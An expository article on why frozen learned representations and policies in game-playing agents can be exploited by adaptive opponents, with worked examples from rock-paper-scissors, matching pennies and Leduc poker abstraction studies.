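# Robustness of fixed learned representations against adversaries that learn from the agent

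## What is a fixed representation, and when does an opponent adapt?

A learning agent is a program that observes its situation, chooses actions and uses the resulting rewards to improve its choices. Most such agents act on a compressed internal summary of what they have observed, and training shapes both the summary and the choices. Developers usually stop both kinds of learning when they deploy the agent. From then on, the agent sorts every new situation by the distinctions it learned in training.

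This works as long as those distinctions remain the ones that matter, but an opponent can change which ones matter. A person or program that studies the agent can look for situations that the summary does not distinguish, or for habits in the agent's choices, and steer play towards them. Work on this problem draws on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward), game theory, and online learning (the theory of making repeated decisions when an opponent may have picked the data).

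### Representations, policies and frozen agents

A representation is the map from what an agent has observed to its internal summary. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) writes it as a function φ from a sequence of observations to a point x in a smaller space. A policy is the rule that turns x into an action, or into a probability for each action. In the survey's example of a self-driving car, x should include the positions and speeds of other vehicles but omit the colour of the buildings. Keeping too much information in x slows learning, while keeping too little makes the best policy unattainable, because no policy can respond to a difference that x omits.

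In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) had programs play rock-paper-scissors in games of 1,000 rounds and gave their learning agents an adjustable memory, called the recall R. With R = 1, an agent sees only what both players did in the previous round, so after the first round its summary takes one of nine values. With R = 10, there are about 3.5 billion possible values. The recall serves as the representation in this example, and the policy sets how often the agent plays rock, paper and scissors for each value of the summary.

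A frozen agent no longer changes once it is in use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix". Their examples include the backgammon program TD-Gammon and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Freezing is sometimes harmless. One checkers program has provably solved its game, so further learning could not improve its results. The code-completion system Cursor Tab, by contrast, keeps learning from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Releasing a model and collecting the data for the next update takes one and a half to two hours. Abel and Precup (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning.

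An agent can keep learning and still have a fixed representation. In the formalism that Behdin and colleagues use, learning is a search through the policies the agent can represent, all of which take the agent's summary as input. If engineers freeze the summary and retrain only the policy, the agent's behaviour changes, but it still can't distinguish between situations that have the same summary.

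### Games, best responses and exploitability

The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function, none of which changes over time. The agent seeks the largest expected sum of rewards, usually counting later ones for less. Littman pointed out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that any other player can then only be part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. With this simplification, every Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy, which assigns a single action to each state.

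Littman proposed the two-player zero-sum Markov game instead. Here the next state and the reward depend on the actions of both players, and one player tries to maximise the reward that the other tries to minimise. Rock-paper-scissors is the special case with only one state. Its payoffs to the agent are:

| Agent plays | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
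| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy. R226Bot, one of the programs in Lanctot and colleagues' collection, plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. Against it, rock earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a round, scissors earns nothing and paper loses 0.4. The best response is therefore to play rock every time, but an agent that does so loses every round once its opponent switches to paper. *StratFormer* (2026) warns of the same problem in poker, where a best response to a wrong model of the opponent can be highly exploitable.

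The minimax value is the most a player can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors it is 0, and the only strategy that guarantees it is to choose each move at random with probability one third. That strategy also earns exactly 0 against R226Bot, which is 0.4 points a round less than a player could earn by exploiting the bot. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) starts from this trade-off, in which equilibrium play secures the value of the game but forgoes whatever a flawed opponent would have given away.

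Exploitability measures the other side of the bargain. For a strategy σ, Li and Huang define it as

exploitability(σ) = max over τ of u(σ, τ) − v

where u(σ, τ) is what an opponent playing τ can expect to win against σ, and v is the opponent's own minimax value. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1 point a round, R226Bot has 0.4 and uniform random play has 0. Researchers who report win rates against a set of stock opponents can miss this quantity altogether. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives that as its reason for measuring exploitability: its appendix warns that fixed baselines can reward brittle agents that live off the quirks of particular opponents.

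Exact figures are available only for small games. For Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck, *NashPG* (2025) lists every decision point and computes the best response exactly. For larger games, it trains a new learner against the frozen policy and uses the learner's winnings as an estimate. This estimate tends to be low, since a better learner might have won more.

### From fixed opponents to adaptive ones

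Lanctot and colleagues' collection of 43 programs, most of them competition entries, includes an example of every kind of opponent relevant here.

| Kind of opponent | What its next move depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, deterministic | Nothing | RockBot always plays rock |
| Fixed, random | Chance | R226Bot plays its 20/20/60 mix |
| Oblivious | A schedule set in advance | PiBot follows a sequence derived from the digits of π |
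| Adaptive, bounded memory | The agent's last few moves | CopyBot plays what would have beaten the agent's previous move |
| Adaptive, unbounded memory | All of the agent's moves so far | FreqBot2 plays what beats the agent's most frequent move |

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives the formal version, writing the agent's loss in round t as a function of all its actions up to and including that round. If the function depends only on the current action, the adversary is oblivious. If it also depends on the m actions before that one, the adversary is m-memory-bounded. If the function is unrestricted, the adversary has unbounded memory. An oblivious adversary can still change its play arbitrarily from round to round, and *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) lets it draw its sequence at random, provided it does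 so in advance. PiBot changes its play but does not adapt, because it never learns anything from the agent.

CopyBot's program never changes, yet it reacts to every move. Whether it behaves like a fixed part of the environment depends on the agent's representation. It does for an agent with R = 1. After the agent plays rock, CopyBot plays paper, so the agent wins with scissors, and the same reasoning wins every later round. An agent with no memory can at best break even on average, whatever mix of moves it settles on. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) concludes that single-agent methods suffice if the opponents do not learn, but the agent's state must also include whatever the opponents react to. This can make the state space large, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with m, as Arora and colleagues observed.

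Opponents with unbounded memory are harder still, because they can punish the agent for its first move for the rest of the game. Positive results on policy regret (the shortfall against the best fixed policy, counting how the adversary would have responded to that policy) therefore generally assume that the adversary's memory is limited.

In some newer work, such as *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024), the opponent responds to the agent's whole policies, including the current one, and not only to its moves. An opponent that sees only moves has to estimate the policy behind them. Against a frozen agent, this disadvantage shrinks over time, at least in situations that recur, because every move comes from the same policy. Arora (2026) notes in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* that if an adversary has a fixed response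 rule and a memory of m episodes, its response stops changing once the agent has played one policy for m episodes in a row.

Arora's examples of adaptive opponents are drivers who adjust to a self-driving car, traders who respond to an algorithm's trading patterns, and attackers who probe a computer network's defences. Of these, only the attackers necessarily want to harm the agent. Opponents also differ in how quickly they change strategy. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues distinguish slow adaptation, where the strategy can shift only by a small bounded amount between rounds, from abrupt changes, which have no such bound.

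### How an adversary learns from the agent

The least demanding way for an opponent to learn about an agent is to watch it play. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network for each program to predict its next move from the last 20 rounds. Accuracy was 100% for RockBot and ranged from 48% to 94% for the competition entries, compared with the 33% expected for a uniformly random player. A network trained on 30 of the programs was about 56% accurate in games between programs that were not in its training data. An opponent can therefore learn a good deal by watching, but only about the situations that ordinary play produces.

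An adversary who can send the agent chosen inputs and read its answers does not face that limit. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this query access. The answers may be final decisions alone or include confidence scores. Scores are more useful to an attacker, who can use them to tell whether a small change to the input has moved the agent closer to a mistake.

The adversary may also obtain a copy of the agent and train against it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) did this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any input but could not read its weights, the numbers set by training. Someone with a copy can play as many practice games as their computing resources allow, possibly without the original's operators noticing. The trained adversary may then follow one unchanging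 strategy in the real match, so that it looks like a fixed opponent to anyone who sees only that match. It still counts as adaptive because it developed its strategy by training against the agent, as did the challengers in Littman's early soccer experiment, which trained against policies that he held fixed.

An adversary can also use its observations of an agent to train an approximate copy. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes attackers who cannot access the target's internals, so they train a substitute policy to approximate its behaviour, possibly with a different learning algorithm, and gather their data from the substitute. How well this works depends on how closely the substitute matches the target in the respects that matter to the attack.

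The usual labels for an attacker's knowledge are ambiguous, so it is safer to state what the attacker can do. NIST uses "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, "black-box" for little or no knowledge, perhaps with query access, and "gray-box" for much of what lies between, including an attacker who knows the feature representation. Wang and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who can run the network but cannot see its weights, which NIST's description of black-box attacks could also cover.

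### Policy failure and representation failure

When an adversary beats a frozen agent, we can't tell from the defeat alone whether the fault is in the agent's policy or its representation. It is a policy failure if a new policy on the same representation would remove the weakness. It is a representation failure if no policy on that representation can remove it, because the representation lacks a needed distinction.

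A policy failure is easy to mistake for a weakness of the representation. Lanctot and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the payoff of each action in each state, and recorded how many points the most successful program in the population won from them per 1,000-round game. The figure fell as the agents' memory grew, from about 995 at R = 1, close to the maximum, to 911 at R = 3, 406 at R = 5 and 9 at R = 10. Uniform random play also lost about 9 points by the same measure, though its true exploitability is 0 (the remainder comes from picking the maximum of noisy estimates). Random play needs no memory, so the agent with R = 1 could have played that way, and its high losses were a policy failure. The agent with R = 10 also broke even against the population on average, which suggests that it had ended up playing more or less at random.

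Plain rock-paper-scissors cannot produce a representation failure in this sense, since even an agent with an empty summary can play safely. Suppose we change the rules so that a lamp, visible to both players, lights up before half the rounds at random, and the agent's rock beats everything on lit rounds. An agent that sees the lamp can guarantee an average of half a point a round by playing rock when it is lit and mixing evenly when it is not. If the agent's representation omits the lamp, the agent must use the same mix in every round. It can then guarantee at most 1/12 of a point, by playing rock half the time, scissors a third and paper a sixth. The difference of 5/12 is the representation failure. Against an opponent that always plays scissors, the omission would not lower the agent's score, because rock wins every round, lit or not.

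One agent can have both failures. If the lamp-blind agent had learned to play rock every time, perhaps from practice against that same opponent, its exploitability would be 1/2. A new policy could recover 1/12 of a point, but the other 5/12 would remain until the agent could see the lamp.

In large games nobody can search every policy, so the test gives stronger evidence of policy failure than of representation failure. If retraining the policy on the frozen representation removes the weakness, it was a policy failure. If retraining does not help, the representation may be at fault, or the training may have been too short or poorly done. Making a stronger case for representation failure requires showing that the representation merges situations that need different play, and that every policy forced to treat them alike performs worse as a result.

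## Why can a representation work against a fixed opponent and fail against an adaptive one?

An agent can treat a fixed opponent as part of the environment because the opponent's moves follow constant probabilities. Much training relies on this simplification, and the resulting representation tends to keep only the distinctions that matter against a fixed opponent.

### Folding the opponent into the environment

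Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, write the simplification as two averages. Suppose that in state s the agent takes action a, while the opponent takes action b with probability σ(b | s). Averaging over the opponent's actions gives the agent a reward function and a transition function of its own:

r_σ(s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) · r(s, a, b)

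P_σ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

When the opponent is fixed and looks only at the current state, the agent's action is the only choice left, so the game is an ordinary Markov decision process whose optimal policy is the agent's best response. The agent therefore needs neither randomness nor any memory beyond the current state. Zhu and Lin (2025) prove this for any number of such opponents in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*.

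Matching pennies is the smallest example. Two players each show heads or tails, and the agent earns 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Against an opponent who shows heads 70% of the time, showing heads earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 a round and showing tails loses an average of 0.4, so the agent should always show heads. No agent can average more than 0.4 against this opponent, however much it remembers, so an empty representation is adequate.

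Both averages require σ(b | s) to be constant. If the opponent reacts to earlier rounds, the probability of b depends on the history as well as on s. The current state then no longer determines the probabilities of what comes next, so the process is no longer Markov. If the opponent instead studies the agent's policy and picks a response to it, σ becomes a function of that policy. Changing the policy then changes the rewards that the agent used to choose it, so there is no single decision process to solve. Remembering more of the game can help against an opponent that reacts to earlier rounds, but not against one that chose its response before the game began.

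### Missing history

If the opponent in matching pennies shows the opposite of whatever the agent showed last, an agent that learned to show heads every time loses every round after the first.

Retraining the agent without giving it a memory helps only up to a point. Suppose it shows heads with probability p in every round. It matches the opponent exactly when its current move differs from its previous one, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Its average payoff is therefore

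2 · 2p(1 − p) − 1 = −(1 − 2p)²

This is never positive, and it is 0 only when the agent tosses a fair coin. An agent that remembers its last move, which takes one bit, can alternate between heads and tails and earn 1 in every round after the first.

The improvement from −1 to 0 comes from a new policy on the same empty representation, so that part of the loss was a policy failure. Whether the remaining gap is a representation failure depends on the goal. An agent that tosses a coin secures the minimax value of matching pennies, which is 0, without remembering anything, so the missing bit does not make the agent exploitable. But if the goal is to do as well as possible against this particular opponent, the representation fails, because no policy that uses it can earn the missing point.

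In larger games, an opponent's memory can cause much more trouble than this. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows that an opponent with memory can turn a game in which both players see the whole state into one with hidden variables. In the paper's construction, the opponent's move sets the next state every second step. Because the opponent remembers the full history, it can pick each state with exactly the same probability as some process with hidden variables would. The agent then faces a partially observable problem even though it sees every state, because the current observation is not enough to predict the next one.

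Therefore, in episodes of H steps, a learner can keep falling behind the best fixed state-based policy until it has played on the order of 2^H episodes, or about a million for H = 20. The opponent in this proof reacts to the history, but the program it follows never changes. The bound also covers learners that store the full history, because memory makes a good response possible but the agent still has to find it.

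### Values that assume the opponent stands still

Some agents go wrong even though they remember everything relevant, because they learned what each action is worth while the opponent stood still. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate this with a game they call Rock-Paper-Scissors+. The rules are the usual ones, except that the winner takes 2 points from the loser, instead of 1, whenever either player has played scissors. The agent's payoffs are:

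| Agent plays | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The minimax strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Suppose the agent trains against an opponent who always uses this mix. Rock earns −0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0, paper earns 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 = 0, and scissors earns −2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 0. Every action is worth 0, so every policy is too. Training therefore favors none of them, and the agent may well settle on playing scissors every time.

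Once the opponent adapts, it plays rock and the agent loses 2 points a round. Even uniform play, which breaks even on average in the ordinary game, loses a third of a point a round to an opponent that always plays rock, since the agent's average score is (0 + 1 − 2)/3.

The agent can't work out how to mix the actions from the three zeros, because the right mix depends on what else the opponent could play. If the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, it earns p − 2s against rock, 2s − r against paper and 2r − 2p against scissors. To avoid losing to any of them, it needs p ≥ 2s, 2s ≥ r and r ≥ p, which is possible only if r = p = 2s, or 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. Brown and colleagues attribute the mistake to assuming that the opponent's strategy is fixed.

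In this small game the mistake is a policy failure, because there is only one situation to represent and an agent with an empty summary can still play the 40/40/20 mix. Retraining against the same fixed opponent would not lead the agent to that mix. It would find the same three zeros again, so the opponent has to be able to respond during training.

The same mistake can become a representation failure in programs that search a few moves ahead and then use a stored value for each position where the search stops. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains that this is difficult because an action's value may depend on how likely the player is to choose it. After the agent's hidden move in Rock-Paper-Scissors+, the game is worth the smallest of the three expressions above, which is 0 if the agent used the minimax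 mix, −1/3 if it played uniformly and −2 if it always plays scissors. A value function that receives only the position cannot return all three numbers.

The poker program that the 2020 paper introduces, ReBeL, therefore works with a larger state, which includes the probability of each hidden situation given what everyone has seen and the players' policies. In a simplified card game where each of two players holds one of 52 cards, this means the public events plus 104 probabilities. In two-player zero-sum games, every state of this enlarged kind has a unique value. (The 2018 paper's remedy is to let the opponent choose among several strategies at the point where the search stops.)

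Chess, Go and backgammon avoid this difficulty because both players see the whole position, so knowing what each position is worth under best play is enough to work out how to play. But values learned from one opponent's mistakes are not values under best play, and they can go out of date even in these games. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, give an example in which two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent starts by taking two, which leaves the player with six stones, a lost position against correct play. But if the player takes two and the opponent wrongly takes two of the remaining four, the player takes the last two and wins.

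In this example, the opponent becomes less likely to repeat an error each time it reaches the same position, so a record of past wins overstates the player's chances in the next game. The failure is in the player's estimate, since no policy on any representation could have guaranteed a win from six stones.

Even a long record of results cannot show whether an opponent will adapt later. Suppose a strategy has an 80% chance of winning against each of two opponents, but after n games one of them adapts and cuts that chance to 40%. The first n results cannot distinguish the two opponents. Lyu and Xu prove that a player can still choose a strategy reliably if the opponent repairs its weaknesses slowly enough, but only by stopping the practice games at a partly random time that the opponent cannot predict. The number of games needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated probability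 of choosing a strategy that has already stopped working well enough. Against an opponent known to be fixed, it would grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε. For a tolerance of 1%, the two factors are 100 and about 4.6.

Hammar and Stadler (2020), in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, simulated an attacker trying to reach the most important machine in a small computer network while a defender strengthened the machines and their ability to detect attacks. When one side learned and the other followed a fixed rule, the learned attack policies were deterministic and the learned defence policies were mostly deterministic. When both sides learned at once, the policies that converged spread substantial probability over several actions. In one of the three network set-ups, the policies kept oscillating instead of converging.

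Hammar and Stadler conclude that deterministic policies are ineffective against adaptive opponents, but they inferred this from the form of the policies and did not train a new attacker against the deterministic defence. Game theory gives good grounds for the inference when both sides act at once. In Littman's grid version of soccer, for instance, a clever defender can block any deterministic attack indefinitely.

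### Situations the fixed opponent never produced

An agent rarely knows the two averages described at the start of this section. It has to estimate them from the games it has played, and a fixed opponent may never make the moves that matter most later.

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, reduce the problem to a pair of games that differ in one payoff. The agent chooses top or bottom, the opponent chooses left or right, and the agent receives:

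| Agent plays | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

An agent that trains against an opponent who always plays right learns that bottom yields 0.75 and top only 0.5, so it plays bottom. In game 2, bottom is also the minimax choice. In game 1, an adaptive opponent will switch to left, leaving the agent with 0, although top would have guaranteed 0.25.

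Unless someone plays left against bottom, the agent cannot tell which of the two games it is in, because all the observations fit both equally well. Data on both of the opponent's replies to top would not help, and neither would any number of further rounds. The agent can hedge by playing top and bottom half the time each, but in either game this guarantees it an eighth of a point less than it could have guaranteed.

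Data that cover the optimal policy can be enough for a single agent to learn it, but Cui and Du prove that with two players, the data must in general also show each player's minimax strategy against everything the other player might try. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) points out that this is a worst-case requirement and shows that weaker coverage is enough in some games. Data from training against one fixed opponent may not provide even that weaker coverage, because they don't show what a different opponent would do.

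The problem also arises in methods designed to produce robust agents. To save computation, Bighashdel and colleagues recorded games between a set of current strategies and used that one record to compute best responses for every player. They warn that such a record may leave out the situations a true best response would exploit. Of the variants they tried in Leduc poker, the one with the best compromise between accuracy and computation deliberately disturbed the players' behaviour during recording so that the games covered a wider range of situations.

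*Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues, 2019) makes a related distinction. Some stored values are correct only in the situations that current play reaches, while others are also correct in situations that would arise if one player deviated. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for computing poker strategies, needs the second kind when it relies on stored values.

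A trained network can, however, handle unfamiliar situations. Kovařík and colleagues trained value networks on randomly generated situations in three games, and the networks generalised well to situations they had not seen. This evidence supports varied training, but it does not show that a network trained on one opponent's habits would generalise as well.

Failures of this kind can lie in the policy or in the representation. In Cui and Du's example, the agent can tell all its options apart but does not know one payoff. Once it has seen that payoff, a new policy on the same representation removes the weakness, so the failure is in the policy. The failure is in the representation if training on a narrow set of situations has also shaped what the representation records. The lamp-blind agent in the modified rock-paper-scissors shows how this could happen. Training against an opponent who always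 plays scissors gives it no reason to record the lamp, so it merges situations that it will need to distinguish against a different opponent. In Go, the adversary that beat KataGo steered games towards rings of connected stones, which ordinary play seldom produces, but that alone does not show whether the policy or the representation was at fault.

### When a fixed representation remains adequate

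How much a fixed representation must contain depends on what its designers want from it, and a guarantee of safety against any opponent can require little. Littman notes that a two-player zero-sum Markov game in which both players see the state always has a minimax policy that depends only on the current state. A summary that preserves the state is therefore enough for safety against any opponent, however adaptive, provided the agent can randomize its actions. In games with alternating turns, such as backgammon, the agent does not need randomness. With private information, as in poker, the agent's own cards and the public events so far also matter. Kovařík and colleagues prove that public information is both necessary and sufficient context for computing optimal values.

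Designers who also want the agent to exploit its opponents need to know what those opponents react to. Suppose every opponent bases its moves on the current state and the last K steps of play. Zhu and Lin prove that the agent then has a deterministic best response that uses the same K steps. The proof adds the last K steps to the state, replacing the oldest step with the newest after each round. The opponents' move probabilities depend only on this enlarged state, so the agent still faces a Markov decision process. If the opponents remember different numbers of steps, the agent needs to match the longest memory.

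The designers may not know the opponent's memory length, K, and *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) treats it as one more thing to learn. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026), a bounded window can approximate even an opponent's unlimited memory with only a small error, but only if the players' behavior meets certain conditions.

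An agent that does not know which kind of opponent it faces may need to remember more than any finite window of recent rounds. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies tosses a coin before the match to decide whether to play the opposite of the agent's last move 70% of the time or copy it 70% of the time. The agent should alternate against the first type and repeat itself against the second. It earns an average of 0.4 a round if it identifies the type correctly and loses 0.4 if it guesses wrong. If it knew the type, it would need to remember only its own last move. Otherwise it has to infer the type from play, and the whole match is better evidence than the last ten rounds. Zhu and Lin show that the best response to such a randomly selected opponent need not fit within any finite window, and that computing it is hard in general.

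A representation can still be small in such cases if it stores the right quantity. In the coin-toss example, a running count of contradictions minus copies holds all the evidence about the opponent's type, so the agent needs to store only that count and its own last move. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues, 2012) describes the program TeamUP, which is built on a similar idea. For each opponent, TeamUP keeps a weighted average of how much the opponent's moves change from round to round, and another of how close those moves come to a best response to some other player's previous move. It uses these averages to classify each opponent as stationary, following a particular player, or neither.

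This was enough for TeamUP to come first, ahead of the original winner, when its designers tested it against the entries to the first Lemonade Stand Game tournament. However, TeamUP classes an opponent that adapts in some other way as "neither", and its summary cannot distinguish that opponent from one that plays at random.

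## What is lost when a representation merges different situations?

Any representation that discards detail maps some different situations to one summary, as TeamUP's does, and the agent then has to treat them alike. (Compressing observations by random projection can have the same effect.)

Designers of game-playing programs often merge situations on purpose, a method they call abstraction, because the full game is too large to solve. They sort the situations into groups, solve a smaller game in which each group counts as a single situation, and then apply the strategy to the full game by giving every situation the action probabilities of its group. State abstraction merges the states of a Markov game, while information abstraction merges things a player might know, such as different hands of cards.

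An agent can merge some situations without losing anything useful. The Leduc poker deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings, and suits never matter, so an agent can treat the two kings as the same card. Merging jacks with queens loses useful information, because a queen beats a jack.

### A two-state example

Suppose a game has two equally likely states, and the opponent always sees which one holds. The agent chooses L or R while the opponent chooses l or r, and the agent receives:

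| Agent plays | State 1, opponent plays l | State 1, opponent plays r | State 2, opponent plays l | State 2, opponent plays r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against an opponent who always plays l, L earns 1 in both states, so an agent that cannot tell the states apart plays L and earns as much as one that can. As with the lamp in the modified rock-paper-scissors, neither training nor testing against this opponent would show that the difference between the states matters.

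Now let the opponent adapt. An agent that merges the states has to play L with the same probability p in both. In state 1 the opponent answers with r, so the agent averages −p. In state 2 it averages p whatever the opponent does. Its overall average is

½ · (−p) + ½ · p = 0

The most the merged agent can guarantee is therefore 0. An agent that sees the state can guarantee ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 0.5 by playing R in state 1 and L in state 2.

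The representation alone causes the loss of half a point, since the guarantee is 0 for every value of p. The opponent only has to play r every time, and training against a fixed opponent that did this would have exposed the problem. An adaptive opponent learns to play r on its own, because it earns more with r than with l.

### Why more detail can make an agent easier to exploit

*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed that an agent can do worse when its representation keeps more distinctions. The paper used Leduc poker, where each player holds one private card and a shared card appears after the first round of betting. A player whose card matches the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins.

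Waugh and colleagues merged the private cards in several ways and reduced the shared card to whether or not it made a pair. They solved each smaller game, then calculated exactly how exploitable the first player's strategy was in the full game. The results are in millibets (thousandths of a small bet) per hand:

| Private cards the agent can tell apart | Opponent has the same abstraction | Opponent has no abstraction |
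|---|---|---|
| None | 755.8 | 219.3 |
| Jacks from the rest | 440.6 | 126.3 |
| Kings from the rest | 272.2 | 69.0 |
| Jacks, queens and kings | 359.9 | 55.2 |

The column headings refer to the opponent in the smaller game. The opponent used to measure exploitability always sees everything. When both players have the same abstraction, an agent that can only tell kings from other cards has an exploitability of 272.2. If both players can also tell jacks from queens, the agent's exploitability rises to 359.9.

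The finer representation does not force this result, since the agent can ignore the extra distinction and play any strategy available with the coarser one. But solving the smaller game yields a strategy in equilibrium with a restricted opponent, and that strategy may exploit restrictions that a real opponent does not have.

A game from the same paper shows how. The agent chooses A or B, the opponent chooses a, b, c or d, and the agent receives:

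| Agent plays | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the smaller game allows the agent only B and the opponent only c. The solution is to play B, which never earns less than 5 in the full game. If the designers add A to the agent's options, the solution switches to A, because A earns 8 against c. But in the full game the opponent answers A with d, and the agent gets 0.

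Giving the opponent more actions in the smaller game can also lower the agent's guarantee in the full game. If the opponent has only a and b, the agent's equilibrium strategies all play B at least 5/8 of the time, and each guarantees at least 3.75 in the full game. If c is added, the only equilibrium strategy plays B 6/11 of the time and guarantees only about 3.27 in the full game. The guarantee drops because the smaller game still lacks d, the action that punishes playing A too often.

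The last column of the poker table points to a remedy. Waugh and colleagues prove that if only the agent's side of the game is abstracted, refining its abstraction never makes the solution more exploitable. Writing u(σ, τ) for what the agent earns with strategy σ against τ, the argument is one line:

max over σ in the finer set of min over τ of u(σ, τ) ≥ max over σ in the coarser set of min over τ of u(σ, τ)

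A finer representation allows every strategy that a coarser one allows, so the agent's best worst-case payoff cannot be lower. The worst case already covers everything a real opponent could do. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) proves the same result for another class of games with private information. Fujii (2023) adds in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* that the solution is then the least exploitable strategy the agent can represent.

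This lets us split an agent's exploitability into representation failure and policy failure. The agent that tells all three ranks apart has an exploitability of 359.9 if its designers also restricted the opponent. Representation failure accounts for 55.2 of this, the lowest exploitability that any strategy on that representation can reach. The remaining 304.7 is policy failure, which can be large even when the representation is perfect. An agent that sees every detail of the game has an exploitability of 491.0 if its designers solved the game against an opponent with the three-rank abstraction. That is more than twice the 219.3 of an agent that ignores its own card until the shared card appears but was solved against an unrestricted opponent.

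An unlucky choice of equilibrium does not explain the effect either. The smaller games can have several equilibria, so Waugh and colleagues also looked for the least exploitable one in each. Choosing it lowered exploitability only from 359.9 to 357.7 for the three-rank abstraction, but from 345.7 to 232.9 in another case.

Merging bets causes the same problem as merging cards. In a version of Leduc poker with free choice of bet size, the agent uses a strategy from a smaller game with fewer bet sizes and rounds each opponent bet to one of those sizes. If the opponent bets five chips into a pot of four, the agent may treat the bet as four chips and misjudge the pot from then on. With only all-in bets in the smaller game, exploitability was 238.0. Adding pot-sized bets for both players raised it to 373.3, and also adding half-pot and double-pot bets lowered it to 94.0. When the smaller game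 allowed the opponent every bet, the corresponding figures were 5.7, 2.8 and 0.4.

Leaving the opponent unrestricted usually takes too much computation in large games. Designers have had good results with restricted opponents, and Waugh and colleagues acknowledge that, roughly speaking, the program with the largest abstract game had won each year's computer poker competition. But winning matches against other entrants does not test how exploitable a program is. According to *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026), finer abstractions can still be expected to do better in most cases, though they sometimes do worse.

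Fujii used the safe arrangement to measure how much individual distinctions are worth. In Goofspiel, players bid numbered cards for prize cards, each worth its face value in points. Fujii hid different combinations of four features from one player of the five-card game and left the other player unrestricted. Averaged over all combinations, seeing the current prize added 0.298 to expected return and seeing the remaining prizes added 0.295, compared with about 0.1 each for the opponent's remaining cards and the score. The last two helped little alone but could help considerably when combined with other features. How much an agent loses by merging two situations therefore depends on what else it can tell apart.

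### Adding detail during play

Another option is to begin with a coarse strategy and solve a more detailed version of the game near its end, when fewer possibilities remain. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) shows that this can also make an agent more exploitable. If the new calculation holds the opponent's earlier choices fixed, it can produce a strategy that loses once the opponent changes them, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors+.

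A safer method limits the opponent's earnings with each hand it might hold to what the old strategy allowed. Schmid tested this in about 2,000 late positions from no-limit Texas hold'em and measured the margin, the smallest reduction in the opponent's earnings over all its possible hands. Without the limit, the average margin was −518.5 chips, where 100 chips make one big blind (a compulsory opening bet), so at least one hand typically became much more profitable for the opponent. With the limit, the average was 8.8 chips, and choosing the strategy with the largest possible margin raised it to 101.5. All three methods used the same detailed view of the cards, so the improvement came from the choice of strategy.

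### How much can approximate merging cost?

Exact duplicates such as the two kings are rare in many games, so designers also merge similar situations. *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2025) bounds the resulting error for a single decision-maker. If the optimal costs of states in the same group differ by at most ε, the estimated cost of any state is off by at most ε/(1 − α), where the discount factor α is the weight given to the next step relative to the current one.

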